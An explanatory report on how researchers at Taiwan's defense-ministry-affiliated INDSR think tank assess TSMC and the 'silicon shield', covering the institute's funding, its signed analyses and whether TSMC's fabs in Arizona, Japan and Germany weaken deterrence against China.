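# Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research on TSMC and the "silicon shield"

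## What is INDSR, and what is the "silicon shield"?

The Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR, 國防安全研究院) is a think tank in Taipei affiliated with Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense. Its staff study the Chinese military, Taiwan's defense policy, cybersecurity and regional security. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force, so much of this work concerns what might stop Beijing from attacking.

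The "silicon shield" (矽盾) is the popular idea that other countries' dependence on Taiwan's chips helps protect Taiwan from Chinese attack. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is central to the idea because it makes most of the world's most advanced processors. INDSR's researchers have discussed the shield for several years, along with the worry that TSMC's new factories abroad undermine it. The weight their views deserve depends partly on what kind of institution INDSR is.

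### A foundation under the defense ministry

INDSR is legally a foundation, not a government office. The ministry approved its creation on March 27, 2018, and the institute registered with the Taipei District Court two days later. The ministry also provided the whole endowment, with NT$50 million in 2018 and another NT$8 million in 2019.

According to INDSR's accounts for 2024, the ministry appoints all nine directors and all three supervisors, who serve renewable three-year terms. The directors appoint a chief executive for a two-year term, with the ministry's prior consent. The ministry also appoints the 9 to 20 members of a strategic advisory panel.

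The Taiwanese government provides most of INDSR's income. Its basic operating subsidy was NT$148.4 million in 2024, or 89% of INDSR's NT$167.5 million income. The share was 93% in 2023, according to INDSR's *中華民國112年度決算* (its accounts for that year), and INDSR's *114年度預算* (its budget for 2025) planned for about 95%. INDSR also earned NT$18.3 million from contracts and grants in 2024, more than half of it from other Taiwanese government bodies, including the foreign ministry and the National Science and Technology Council. Including that money, the state supplied roughly 95% of INDSR's income that year.

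These powers over people and money make it unlikely that the institute would stray far from the ministry's outlook for long, and its researchers probably take the Chinese threat as given. But they do not show that the ministry dictates what a researcher writes about TSMC, and an INDSR article is not a statement of Taiwanese policy. In the 2023 accounts, INDSR calls itself Taiwan's only defense think tank with an official background and credits that status for its role in "1.5-track" diplomacy, meetings that mix officials with academics. The South China Morning Post, on its topic page *Institute for National Defence and Security Research (INDSR)*, calls it Taiwan's "top military think tank."

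### What INDSR publishes

The institute's publications range from books to notes of a few pages. Each year it issues one report on Indo-Pacific security, one on China's politics and armed forces, and one on defense technology. Its anonymously reviewed academic journal, *戰略與評估* (Strategy and Assessment), published one issue with three articles in 2024. An English periodical, *Defense Security Brief*, carried 12 articles that year, and a themed series, *國防情勢特刊* (Defense Situation Special Edition), carried 22.

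Most of INDSR's writing on chips appears in its short pieces. It publishes these in an ongoing commentary series, *國防安全即時評析*, which had 134 issues in 2023, and in the Defense Security Biweekly (國防安全雙週報). INDSR merged the biweekly into the commentary series in August 2023 but had revived it by May 2025. It published 25 issues over the next year, returning to its earlier pace.

Issue 81 of INDSR's *國防安全雙週報* (June 9, 2023) is fairly typical. It has 19 articles, most of them four to six pages long, each listing its author's name and research division. The opening articles all cover the news, then what it means for security, then what the author expects next. The cover carries a disclaimer that the contents and recommendations are the authors' opinions and do not represent the institute's position.

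That sentence is missing from later issues of INDSR's *國防安全雙週報*, including issue 87 (May 2025) and the cover and contents pages of issue 112 (2026). INDSR may have dropped it on purpose or lost it in a redesign. The articles still carry individual names, and nothing suggests that the institute now adopts their conclusions as its own, so it is safest to credit each view to its author and date.

INDSR does not appear to have published any institutional study of the silicon shield. It has published scattered signed articles, mostly in Chinese, on current chip news. A typical one, by the analyst Lin Chia-yi (林佳宜) in issue 96 of INDSR's *國防安全雙週報* (2025), covers a Taiwanese plan to restrict chip exports to South Africa. There are also many remarks to the press, though the number is unclear. In the text of its 2025 budget, INDSR claims an average of 170 media appearances a month during 2023, but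 in a table a few lines later it puts citations by the media, industry and academia at 80.

INDSR came closest to a collective discussion of the silicon shield at a public seminar on December 8, 2023, titled "How long can the silicon shield protect us?", which it held with National Chengchi University. Two INDSR researchers and one academic spoke. INDSR's 2023 accounts summarize their opinions in one paragraph without attributing them, so the same paragraph expresses confidence in Taiwan's lead in chips and flatly denies that the shield works. Elsewhere in the accounts, INDSR itself calls Taiwan's strategic position in semiconductors irreplaceable, but it gives this as the reason for Europe's interest in Taiwan and draws no conclusion about deterrence.

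Some of the institute's work is also closed to the public. It marked the November 2025 issue of its special edition, INDSR's *國防情勢特刊* (2025), as restricted reading. That issue covered Taiwan's defense budget and the threat of invasion. Researchers could be giving the ministry a different view of chips in private than the one they publish.

### Foundries, fabs and two kinds of market share

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A foundry is a company that makes chips designed by other firms. TSMC, for example, manufactures processors designed by Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Engineers call each generation of chipmaking technology a process node and name it in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. "Leading-edge" production uses the newest nodes.

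People often confuse two figures about Taiwan's position in chipmaking. The first is a company's share of foundry revenue, which covers what customers pay foundries for old and new chips alike. TSMC takes well over half of the world total, and wafers from its fabs in Japan count toward that share just as wafers from Taiwan do. The second is the share of leading-edge production, which covers only the newest kinds of chip and can be measured by place. The silicon shield depends on where chips are made, because an invasion would strike production in Taiwan.

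Figures for Taiwan's share of chipmaking usually come from a 2023 estimate by the US International Trade Commission. According to Roger Chifeng Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, the commission put Taiwan at about 21% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity, over a third of its logic chips (which process data rather than store it), and around 92% of the most advanced logic chips, those below 10 nm. Taiwan clearly still leads at the newest nodes, but the widely cited 92% figure is dated. TSMC has since moved on to 2 nm, so "below 10 nm" now includes chips several generations behind the newest.

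Different measures of Taiwan's share of chipmaking are easily confused. In a summary of its own seminar, INDSR says that as many as 60% of chips come from Taiwan. That is nearly three times the commission's figure for capacity and far below its figure for advanced logic. The number probably comes from Taiwan's share of the foundry business, which is usually put at about 60%.

### Addison's argument

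The phrase comes from the journalist Craig Addison, who set out the idea in a 2000 newspaper opinion piece and a 2001 book, *Silicon Shield: Taiwan's Protection Against Chinese Attack*. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, brought it to a much wider audience in a 2021 article in *Foreign Affairs*.

Later accounts of Addison emphasize different parts of his argument. Domino Theory, an online magazine, presents his 2000 piece mainly as a point about China, which needed Taiwan's chips and so would not risk losing them. Liu, a political scientist at National Sun Yat-sen University, describes the book as a point about the United States and other rich economies, which would want to prevent any attack that cut off their electronics. The book covered Taiwan's dominance in information-technology hardware generally, while today's version of the argument rests largely on leading-edge chips from a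 single company. Those chips are harder to replace, and the argument now also depends on where that company builds and on export rules that Taiwan does not write.

The two halves are separate arguments, and either could fail while the other held.

**China's own dependence.** Here Beijing holds back because war would cut off chips that China needs.

1. *Chinese industry relies on chips from Taiwan.* This assumes that China cannot make them or buy them elsewhere, and that Taiwan is still selling. Before the US election of November 2024, Domino Theory put Taiwan's share of China's chip imports at about 36% and described China as nowhere near its goal of producing 70% of its own chips by 2025. But American export controls had already made TSMC's advanced chips hard for Chinese buyers to get. A country that has lost access to the best chips in peacetime has less to lose by going to war.
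2. *War would end the supply.* This assumes that China could not capture the fabs in working order. The assumption looks sound, because TSMC depends on unwritten know-how among its engineers and on equipment and software that the United States and its allies control. If Beijing came to believe otherwise, the chips would turn from a reason for restraint into a prize, and Liu warns that such concentrated production may tempt a great power to seize it.
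3. *China's leaders would find that loss too high a price.* This assumes that economic cost weighs heavily against their political aims. Chien-Huei Wu, a researcher at Taiwan's national academy, Academia Sinica, told Domino Theory that China would invade out of nationalism or national pride and "not for TSMC." Mark Liu, as TSMC's chairman, said in 2023 that semiconductors would neither cause a Chinese invasion nor prevent one.

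Most of the experts Domino Theory interviewed considered this half of the theory out of date. Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, thought it had been truer in 2000, when China wanted Taiwan's help to build up its technology sector and TSMC wanted China's cheap labor and growing market. Export controls have weakened the first step, but Chinese dependence would grow again if Washington relaxed them. Wu's objection is different because it concerns what China's leaders want, which cannot be determined from trade figures.

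**Outside intervention.** Here Beijing holds back because countries that need Taiwan's chips, above all the United States, might defend the island.

1. *Those countries need the chips.* This assumes that they could not find substitutes within the span of a war, which is why TSMC's overseas fabs cause such argument. The present dependence is real enough. Liu cites US agencies' estimate that Taiwan supplies over 90% of American imports of advanced logic chips, and studies in which a major disruption raises US logic-chip prices by more than half. TSMC also makes chips for the F-35 fighter.
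2. *The need would lead them to fight.* This assumes that fighting is a better way to keep the chips than the alternatives, such as paying for fabs at home. As Liu points out, economic interdependence does not turn into a military commitment by itself.
3. *Beijing expects them to fight.* Deterrence works on the attacker's beliefs, so this assumes that Chinese leaders read a commercial need as a military intention. The United States has no treaty that obliges it to defend Taiwan and has long avoided a firm promise either way.
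4. *Beijing expects their intervention to defeat the invasion or make it too costly.* This assumes enough ships, aircraft and missiles in the right place. Chips may supply the motive, but they do not supply the forces.

The second step is the weakest. In 2024 two scholars demonstrated a war game at INDSR that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had used to simulate a Chinese landing 24 times. In most runs, according to INDSR, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and Taiwan's economy suffered severe damage. Fabs need steady power, imported chemicals and thousands of engineers, so they would probably not keep running during such a war. Chips therefore give Washington a strong reason to prevent a war over Taiwan, but less reason to join one that has already begun.

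It is also hard to tell what the chips contribute. Wu gave Domino Theory several reasons for the United States to protect Taiwan that are unrelated to semiconductors: America's global leadership, its defense treaty with Japan, and its credibility as a democratic power in the region. If those reasons are enough, American forces might come to Taiwan's aid without a silicon shield, and China's restraint since 2000 is not evidence that the shield works.

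## Do INDSR's researchers think TSMC deters a Chinese attack?

Some INDSR researchers think TSMC helps deter a Chinese attack, but only as one part of a larger deterrent. Jiang Hsin-biao (江炘杓) put this most clearly in October 2025, when he wrote that the economic damage of a war over Taiwan is a persuasive reason for China not to start one. Other INDSR researchers either describe the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips without claiming that it restrains China, or explain American support for Taiwan without mentioning chips. None of their articles explains step by step how a need for chips would change a decision in Beijing.

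### Dependence in the 2022 special issue

In 2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, INDSR published a special issue on supply chains by Shu Hsiao-huang (舒孝煌), Lin Chia-yi (林佳宜) and colleagues. The editors introduce Lin's chapter as a study of the chips that in recent years "created Taiwan's silicon shield." They treat the shield as something readers already accept and do not explain how it works.

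In her chapter, Lin writes that TSMC took 53% of the world's foundry revenue in 2021, and she puts the combined share of Taiwan's large foundries at nearly 64%. The company shares she lists add up to 62% in her text and 63% in her table, probably because of rounding. For newer chips, she cites the research firm IC Insights, which gave TSMC 62.8% of the market below 10 nm in 2020 and Samsung the other 37.2%. That is far below the 90% or more that people usually quote for Taiwan. The two estimates may cover different products, but if Samsung did supply over a third of these chips, TSMC's customers could buy at least some of them elsewhere.

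Lin also reports that Taiwan meets more than half of the European Union's demand for chips. She cites Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, as saying that most of the world's factories would stop within three weeks if Taiwan could no longer export. Breton was promoting a plan to make more chips in Europe, so he had a reason to stress the danger. Lin writes that the chip industry usually kept one or two months of stock, which would suggest a slower collapse. But one missing part can stop a car plant, and a new order took at least 12 weeks to arrive, so severe disruption within a few months seems plausible even if three weeks is too short.

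Lin does not argue that any of this deters China. She treats the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan as a risk to Taiwan's customers, who are trying to reduce it with subsidies for local fabs and a joint American and European warning system for shortages. She concludes that companies and governments will keep rearranging the supply chain for years.

Shu's chapter, on American defense supplies, is similar. He relays a congressional task force's warning that a major event in Taiwan, whether a storm, an economic shock or a war, could shut down most of the world's chipmaking capacity. He adds that the Pentagon buys few chips directly, and those through American companies. Many more reach the military inside commercial equipment and weapons, but the economy's need for Taiwan's chips is probably a stronger motive for Washington than the military's own orders.

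Lin notes in her chapter that before the war, the United States got over 90% of its chipmaking neon from Ukraine. She does not use this as evidence against the silicon shield, but American dependence on that gas did not stop Russia from invading or bring American troops to Ukraine's defense. The comparison is loose, because the neon business is much smaller than TSMC's and chipmakers could look for other sources, if slowly. But it does show that a country can supply something important to American industry and still have to fight without American troops.

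### Chips as a cost of war

Jiang's article, in issue 98 of INDSR's Defense Security Biweekly, discusses a conference that the institute held in Taipei on October 8, 2025. INDSR's chairman, the army general Huo Shou-yeh (霍守業), opened it by saying that Taiwan had the world's most advanced semiconductor industry and that a war in the Taiwan Strait would become a global crisis. His remarks probably represent the institute's views more than a signed article does. But he mentioned chips to explain why other countries should care about Taiwan. To deter an attack, he called for military strength built together with those countries.

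Huo and Jiang call this "integrated deterrence," a term from the 2022 US National Defense Strategy. Jiang explains that it has three elements:

- **Denial:** defenses good enough to convince an attacker that the attack would fail.
- **Resilience:** the ability to survive an attack, recover and keep society running.
- **Cost imposition:** making the attacker pay a political, economic or military price far above what it expects to gain.

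Jiang thinks Taiwan's chips make economic deterrence a highly persuasive part of cost imposition. He writes that Taiwan produces over 90% of the world's advanced chips and is therefore a "single point of failure" (a part whose breakdown stops a whole system) for artificial intelligence, 5G networks and the car industry. A war would cut off the chips and cause a worldwide recession, so other countries have a selfish interest in peace.

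Jiang's argument is incomplete because a recession would hurt not only China but also the countries that are supposed to punish it. He lists sanctions among the ways to punish China, but governments would have to adopt them just as their own industries were running out of chips. They might do so, but they might also press Taiwan to settle quickly so that the fabs could reopen. Jiang does not consider that possibility, and chips take up only a small part of his article. His table of the conference's themes includes military strategy, social resilience, diplomacy, new technology and the general security situation, but not chips.

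Another researcher in the same issue, Charles Wang (汪哲仁), gives more of a reason why outsiders might act. He writes about deals among American AI companies, including Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centers announced in January 2025. Stargate combines Japanese and Middle Eastern money with American software and chips made in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Wang argues that investment on this scale creates a kind of alliance, which will influence each country's strategic choices even without a formal agreement. This is close to the case for outside intervention, since governments may want to protect their companies' investments. But Wang does not claim that anyone would go to war over them, and most of the data centers are not in Taiwan.

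Wang Chan-hsi (王占璽), also in issue 98 of the INDSR biweekly, writes that China still cannot make the advanced chips it wants, which severely limits its work on artificial intelligence, electric cars and quantum technology. He expects China's plan for 2026 to 2030 to reduce reliance on supply chains led by the United States, in preparation for a long rivalry. He is writing about economic policy and does not discuss an invasion. But if he is right, China's leaders see their need for foreign chips as a weakness to eliminate, and any restraint it provides will fade as they succeed. He does not expect them to succeed quickly.

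### Deterrence without chips

William Chung (鍾志東) explains American policy toward Taiwan without mentioning semiconductors. His article, in issue 100 of INDSR's biweekly (November 2025), is about the meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30, 2025. Many people had expected Trump to use Taiwan as a bargaining chip, and the Wall Street Journal had reported that Xi wanted him to declare that the United States opposed Taiwanese independence. Trump said afterward that they did not discuss Taiwan. Chung thinks Beijing avoided the subject because the disagreement was too deep and might have spoiled the other talks.

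He argues that Washington's relations with Taipei depend on its relations with Beijing. The United States signed a defense treaty with Taiwan in 1954, after fighting China in Korea, and cut official ties in 1979 to work with China against the Soviet Union. As long as the United States and China remain rivals, he writes, Washington will not easily give Taiwan up. But he expected Washington to be cautious about large arms sales and other sensitive matters before the visits that Trump and Xi planned for 2026.

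Chung writes that Trump keeps the peace by refusing to say whether he would defend Taiwan, maintaining a military that China fears, and rejecting China's claim that Taiwan's status is already settled. The article covers only one summit, so it cannot show that Chung considers chips unimportant. But the history he recounts poses a problem for the silicon shield theory, because the United States promised to defend Taiwan before TSMC was founded in 1987.

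In the same issue of the INDSR biweekly, Su Tzu-yun (蘇紫雲) focuses on deterrence by denial, arguing that a better air-defense network would make China less tempted to gamble on an attack. He estimates that a cruise missile launched from the Chinese warships now patrolling near Taiwan could reach its target in about three minutes. Among civilian targets, he worries most about energy and electricity, and he notes that China's military practiced a strike on a Taiwanese natural gas terminal in an April 2025 exercise. Su does not discuss chips here, but China could stop much of Taiwan's chip production by attacking the energy supply, without landing troops or hitting a fab.

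### Chips as leverage against South Africa

In September 2025, Lin went further than she had in 2022 and examined, in issue 96 of INDSR's biweekly, a case in which Taiwan considered using chips to put pressure on another government. That July, South Africa had announced that it was downgrading Taiwan's representative office in Pretoria, the capital, and moving it out of the city. Only commercial offices in Johannesburg and Cape Town would remain. Taiwan's foreign ministry said this broke a 1997 agreement and looked into restricting chip exports in response. When Lin wrote, officials had not yet decided which chips to restrict.

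Lin thought the threat could deter South Africa and other African governments that might consider doing the same. Her word for this, 威懾, has a sense of intimidation, while Jiang uses 嚇阻, the usual term in Taiwan for military deterrence. Lin suggested that Taiwan could make export limits a regular policy tool, aimed at particular high-end chips as American controls are.

Lin's figures make the threat look weak. South Africa bought only about 8.8 million rand (roughly $500,000) of chips directly from Taiwan in 2023. Most of the Taiwanese chips it uses arrive inside equipment from Europe and the United States. Lin predicts serious trouble for the car industry, which accounts for 5.2% of South Africa's economy. But she also says South Africa gets most of its automotive chips from China, and Chinese factories could fill part of any gap in older types. Taiwan's real advantage is in the advanced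 chips used in data centers, which China could not soon replace.

Lin calls the policy a high-risk gamble, because South Africa might move closer to Beijing and its people might feel that Taiwan was punishing them. She recommends restricting only high-end chips, acting together with the United States, Japan and Europe, and presenting Taiwan as a reliable supplier to everyone else.

Even if export limits worked against South Africa, that would be weak evidence that chips could deter an invasion. Taiwan can impose, narrow or lift an export limit, and South Africa could end the dispute by reversing its decision about an office. In a war, the fighting would probably stop chip production whatever Taiwan wanted, leaving Taiwan unable to offer to restore supply in return for a concession. The loss would hurt Taiwan and its friends as well as China. China is also a far bigger customer than South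 Africa, so cutting it off in peacetime would cost Taiwan a great deal. Beijing regards control of Taiwan as a question of national territory, which is much harder to concede than the name and address of an office.

### Would Beijing put chips before politics?

Critics who think Beijing would put politics first can cite a skeptical remark that Mark Liu, TSMC's former chairman, made in 2023. He was more hopeful in August 2022, when he told CNN that an invasion would leave TSMC's factories "non-operable" and cause "great economic turmoil" on both sides, and that the company's role in China's economy was therefore a deterrent (Taipei Times, 2022). Liu had reason to reassure TSMC's worried customers, so the later remark is probably the better guide to what he believes.

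Taiwan's economics ministry has also been wary of the idea. In a 2021 statement quoted by the Taipei Times (2022), it preferred to say that Taiwan had "an important position in the global supply chain." According to the Taipei Times (2024), Wu Jieh-min (吳介民), a sociologist at Academia Sinica, similarly wanted to talk less about Taiwan's safety and more about the stability of the world economy, an approach he called "Silicon Shield 2.0" in August 2024. Huo and Jiang use much the same language. It works well for winning support abroad, but it doesn't address how much Beijing cares about that stability.

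This is difficult because, under Jiang's definition of cost imposition, the cost has to be far greater than the gain the attacker expects, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what it thinks unification is worth. Wang Chan-hsi offers a clue in the INDSR biweekly, where he expects every economic goal in China's new plan to come second to political security and social stability. Leaders with those priorities might accept a deep recession in order to take Taiwan, or they might avoid a war because a deep recession could set off protests. In the second case, chips would have some deterrent value, but so would anything else that damaged the Chinese economy, including a blockade of its oil imports or the loss of its export markets.

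### Could the chips invite an attack?

Some people in China may see TSMC as an incentive to attack rather than a deterrent. Taipei Times' *'Silicon shield' not enough* (2023) reports that Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said in January 2023 that lecturers and public officials in China had called Taiwan's lead in chips a further reason to invade. This evidence is secondhand, and lecturers' remarks do not reveal what Xi intends.

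The fabs are also exposed. They lie on the narrow plain along Taiwan's west coast, which is about 130 km from China at its nearest point, and the Taipei Times reported that most are close to beaches where military planners think an invasion force might land. Chinese troops could reach the fabs early, but fighting around them would make the troops less likely to capture anything that still worked.

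Mark Liu's answer, that the factories would be useless after an invasion, addresses only the hope of running them. Export controls already keep many of TSMC's best chips out of China, so destroying the fabs might hurt the United States more than China. A Chinese leader who thought in terms of relative power could see that as an advantage. Jiang's argument about a worldwide recession has the same weakness, because it concerns the total damage more than who would suffer most.

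### Threatening to destroy the fabs

In the 2021 article "Broken Nest," published in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, the US-based scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. Beijing would then know in advance that taking the island would not give it Taiwan's most valuable industry. McKinney and Harris favored this partly because they doubted that the United States could keep deterring China by threatening to defeat an invasion.

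Taiwanese officials disliked the idea of destroying TSMC's plants. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that there was no need to blow up TSMC, because it could not produce advanced chips without equipment and materials from abroad. In 2023, after an American congressman raised the subject, the defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone bombing the company's plants.

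Chen's point is strong. If captured fabs would stop working anyway, a plan to demolish them adds little to the loss China should already expect. The plan would help deter an attack only if Chinese leaders believed they could get the factories running again, and it would not deter an invasion launched for political reasons. The threat might also weaken the case for outside help, since countries that wanted to save their chip supply would have less reason to fight if Taiwan had promised to destroy it. It also fits badly with Lin's advice, because Taiwan would find it hard to present itself as the world's reliable supplier while announcing plans to blow up its own factories.

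## Do fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany weaken the shield?

TSMC's fabs abroad probably weaken the shield, but mainly the part that relies on other countries to intervene. A country that makes its own advanced chips loses less if Taiwan's factories stop, so it has less reason to fight for them. China's dependence on Taiwan hardly changes, because Beijing could not count on chips from Arizona during a war. The effect is small so far, since all of TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm production is still in Taiwan.

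INDSR's Lin Chia-yi, writing about the American and European subsidy laws in 2022, doubted that American subsidies would move much of the supply chain. TSMC's plans for Arizona were then a small fraction of their present size.

### Lin on the American law

President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022. Later that month, in issue 61 of INDSR's Defense Security Biweekly, Lin explained that the act set aside $52.7 billion for the American chip industry, including $39 billion in incentives, and added a 25% tax credit for factories. Companies that took the money could not expand production of chips more advanced than 28 nm in China for ten years.

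Lin thought the subsidies were too small to change where companies built. TSMC was then planning to invest $12 billion in Arizona, and she estimated that it could receive $5.4 billion. That was less than 15% of the $40 billion to $44 billion it expected to spend on plants and equipment in 2022 alone. She also cited an industry estimate that fully self-sufficient local supply chains would raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. She believed the law's real purpose was to hold back China's chip industry and tempt foreign companies into leaving important technology in the United States.

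She also predicted that the law would affect South Korea more than Taiwan. China took 39% of South Korea's chip exports in 2021, and the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix had large factories in China that they could not expand if they accepted American money. TSMC's Chinese sales had already fallen from about 20% of its revenue to about 10%. Lin concluded that the law would have a relatively small effect on Taiwan's industry. She was referring to business, and her article does not mention the silicon shield.

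Lin's doubts about relocation look wrong in hindsight. TSMC's planned American investment reached $165 billion in March 2025, which Taiwan News attributed largely to pressure from Washington. It rose to $265 billion in July 2026, 22 times the figure she used. These totals are planned rather than spent, but several of the fabs are under construction.

Lin's reasoning about subsidies has held up better than her forecast. TSMC's award under the act was $6.6 billion, about 2.5% of the current plan, so it cannot explain most of the expansion. In *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce credited the latest increase to a trade and investment deal with Taiwan announced that January. Hsueh, Chen and Chi report in *TSMC Expands US Investment, Taiwan Defends Tech Leadership* that experts attribute it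 to customer demand and global competition. Lin considered U.S. subsidies but not the possibility of tariff threats, and she wrote before the boom in artificial intelligence.

Her prediction about South Korea is harder to judge. In October 2022 Washington introduced export controls that affected the same Korean factories in China, so the subsidy law's effects are difficult to separate from those of the controls.

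### The European law

In April 2022, in issue 52 of INDSR's biweekly, Lin discussed what the European Chips Act would mean for Taiwan's industry. The European Commission had proposed the act that February to raise the European Union's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030, about twice its share at the time. The act took effect in September 2023. Taiwan's economic office in Brussels put EU funding for the act's research program, which covers chip design, pilot production lines and training, at €3.3 billion.

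The EU Chips Act's main result for TSMC is a fab in Dresden. *Challenges Faced by TSMC and Its Suppliers in Expanding to Europe* (Chen and Tsai, 2025) reports that the European Commission approved €5 billion in German subsidies for the €10 billion plant. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors called it very unlikely that the EU would reach its 20% target, citing a forecast of 11.7% for 2030. *Taiwan's Edge Tested as EU Pushes Chips Act 2.0* (Chang and Chi) reports that all 27 member states have since backed a revision of the act, partly because they fear falling behind in advanced manufacturing.

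Lin Ya-ling (林雅鈴) opens a 2023 INDSR chapter, also on Europe, by describing the reorganization of supply chains as a Western effort to rely less on Chinese manufacturing. That is true of many industries, but for advanced chips Western governments depend most on Taiwan. Spreading production across more countries will therefore also reduce their reliance on a friendly supplier.

### The fabs in late 2026

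TSMC calls its next processes A16 (1.6 nm) and A14 (1.4 nm). The table lists the five Arizona fabs it has begun work on and those in Japan and Germany.

| Fab | Process | Status or expected start | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1 | 4 nm | In production | TSMC |
| Arizona 2 | 3 nm | Volume production in second half of 2027 | TSMC |
| Arizona 3 | 2 nm and A16 | Equipment arrives from September 2027 | TSMC |
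| Arizona 4 | 2 nm or newer | Early site work | TSMC |
| Arizona 5 | 2 nm or newer | Groundbreaking in December 2026; no production date | TSMC |
| Kumamoto 1 | 12 to 28 nm | In production since December 2024 | TSMC majority; Sony, Denso and Toyota |
| Kumamoto 2 | 3 nm | 2028 | TSMC majority; Sony, Denso and Toyota |
| Dresden | 12 to 28 nm | 2027 | TSMC 70%; Bosch, Infineon and NXP 10% each |

The Arizona project is by far the largest of the three. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. Monica Chen of DIGITIMES reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) that the first fab is already contributing to TSMC's profits. The second was due to start receiving equipment in the last quarter of 2026 and has a target of volume production in the second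 half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

Reports disagree on the total investment. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) says that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, added another $100 billion at the December groundbreaking, for a possible total of $365 billion. The Phoenix Focal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026) attributes the $365 billion figure to President Trump and says the company confirmed only $265 billion. The lower figure is safer because it matches formal statements from TSMC and the American government.

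The Japanese and German fabs mostly make or will make older chips. TSMC planned for 55,000 wafers a month at the first Kumamoto fab and 40,000 in Dresden, mainly for cars and industrial equipment. But it now plans to make 15,000 wafers a month of more advanced 3 nm chips at the second Kumamoto fab, which it first intended for 6 nm and 7 nm chips.

### What stays in Taiwan

TSMC is still expanding in Taiwan. It plans another 3 nm fab in the southern city of Tainan, which is due to start production in the first half of 2028, and is converting some 5 nm capacity to 3 nm, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). It also develops new processes in Taiwan and introduces them there first. Its Taiwanese fabs began making 3 nm chips at the end of 2022, almost five years before the second Arizona fab is due to.

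Taiwan's government wants to keep that lead. In late 2025 officials described their rule for overseas fabs as "N-2," which requires the technology to be at least two generations behind the newest in Taiwan. The previous rule, "N-1," required a gap of one generation. Most of TSMC's timetable fits N-2, but the third Arizona fab might not. TSMC plans to start making A14 chips, the generation after A16, in Taiwan in 2028. If Arizona began making A16 chips soon afterward, it would be only one generation behind, unless officials counted the generations differently.

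The rule protects Taiwan's commercial lead better than it protects the silicon shield. In peacetime, customers pay more for the newest chips, which TSMC can sell only from Taiwan, but in a war they would accept chips two generations old. The first Arizona fab has already begun producing Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which are made with a 4 nm process and used in many AI data centers.

### How much would survive the loss of Taiwan?

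Wei said in April 2025 that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond would be in Arizona once the company finished the six fabs it was then planning. That is roughly the share that would remain if Taiwan's fabs stopped.

Suppose TSMC makes 30 of every 100 of these wafers in Arizona and the other 70 in Taiwan. Without Taiwan, only the 30 remain. North American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, so they might normally take 75 of the 100. Arizona could then meet 40% of their usual demand (30 ÷ 75) if it sold to no one else. Apple or Nvidia would face a severe shortage, but Arizona's output would probably far exceed the American military's needs, because the military uses a small fraction of these chips.

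The 30% could be too low now that TSMC plans ten fabs, although its expansion in Taiwan will offset some of the increase. The estimate is also based on the assumption that Arizona can work alone, which it cannot yet do. AI processors need advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit, and much of that work takes place in Taiwan. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reports that TSMC aims to open its first such plant in Arizona by 2029. Until then, some chips made in Arizona could be unusable unless a factory across the Pacific packages them.

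Kumamoto will add less. TSMC does not publish its 3 nm capacity by site, but if its Taiwanese fabs made 150,000 3 nm wafers a month in 2028 (a round number for illustration), Kumamoto's 15,000 would be 9% of the two countries' total.

Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips outside Taiwan, so the loss of Taiwan would leave a larger share of world supply than of TSMC's own. In 2024 the US Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group forecast that Taiwan's share of world capacity for logic chips below 10 nm would fall from 69% in 2022 to 47% in 2032. If so, the share located outside Taiwan would rise from 31% to 53%. The forecast came before most of the Arizona expansion, so the share outside Taiwan in 2032 may be higher. But customers could not switch to another company's fabs at once, because they would have to redesign their chips for its process, which usually takes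 a year or more.

### The effect on China

Almost none of the surviving supply from TSMC's overseas fabs would help China replace what it would lose with Taiwan's fabs. The United States would be very unlikely to loosen its export controls during a war over Taiwan. Japan and Germany might be slower to cut China off, but China can make many of the mature chips that the fabs in Kumamoto and Dresden produce.

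The expansion could even make an attack less attractive to Beijing. Each new fab in Arizona reduces the risk that losing Taiwan's fabs would hurt the United States more than China. Governments with their own fabs could also more easily sustain the sanctions that Jiang Hsin-biao includes in his case for deterrence.

None of this helps if China's leaders would accept any economic loss to take Taiwan. But if they do weigh economic losses, fabs abroad leave China's own losses about the same and reduce the damage to its rivals.

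### The effect on Taiwan's friends

According to the dilution argument, overseas fabs reduce other countries' stake in Taiwan's survival. UNU-CRIS's *Chips and Science Act* (2025), a brief from a United Nations University institute in Bruges, says American factories could alter Taiwan's strategic significance. Li (2025) reports in *TSMC chip plans in US fuel China security fears in Taiwan* that the fear spread in Taiwan after the March 2025 announcement.

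The argument is sound but limited. If the United States would fight partly to save its chip supply, it has less reason to fight once some of that supply is safe in Arizona. Some Americans would welcome that. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Lyle Goldstein (2026) presents the shield as a danger to the United States.

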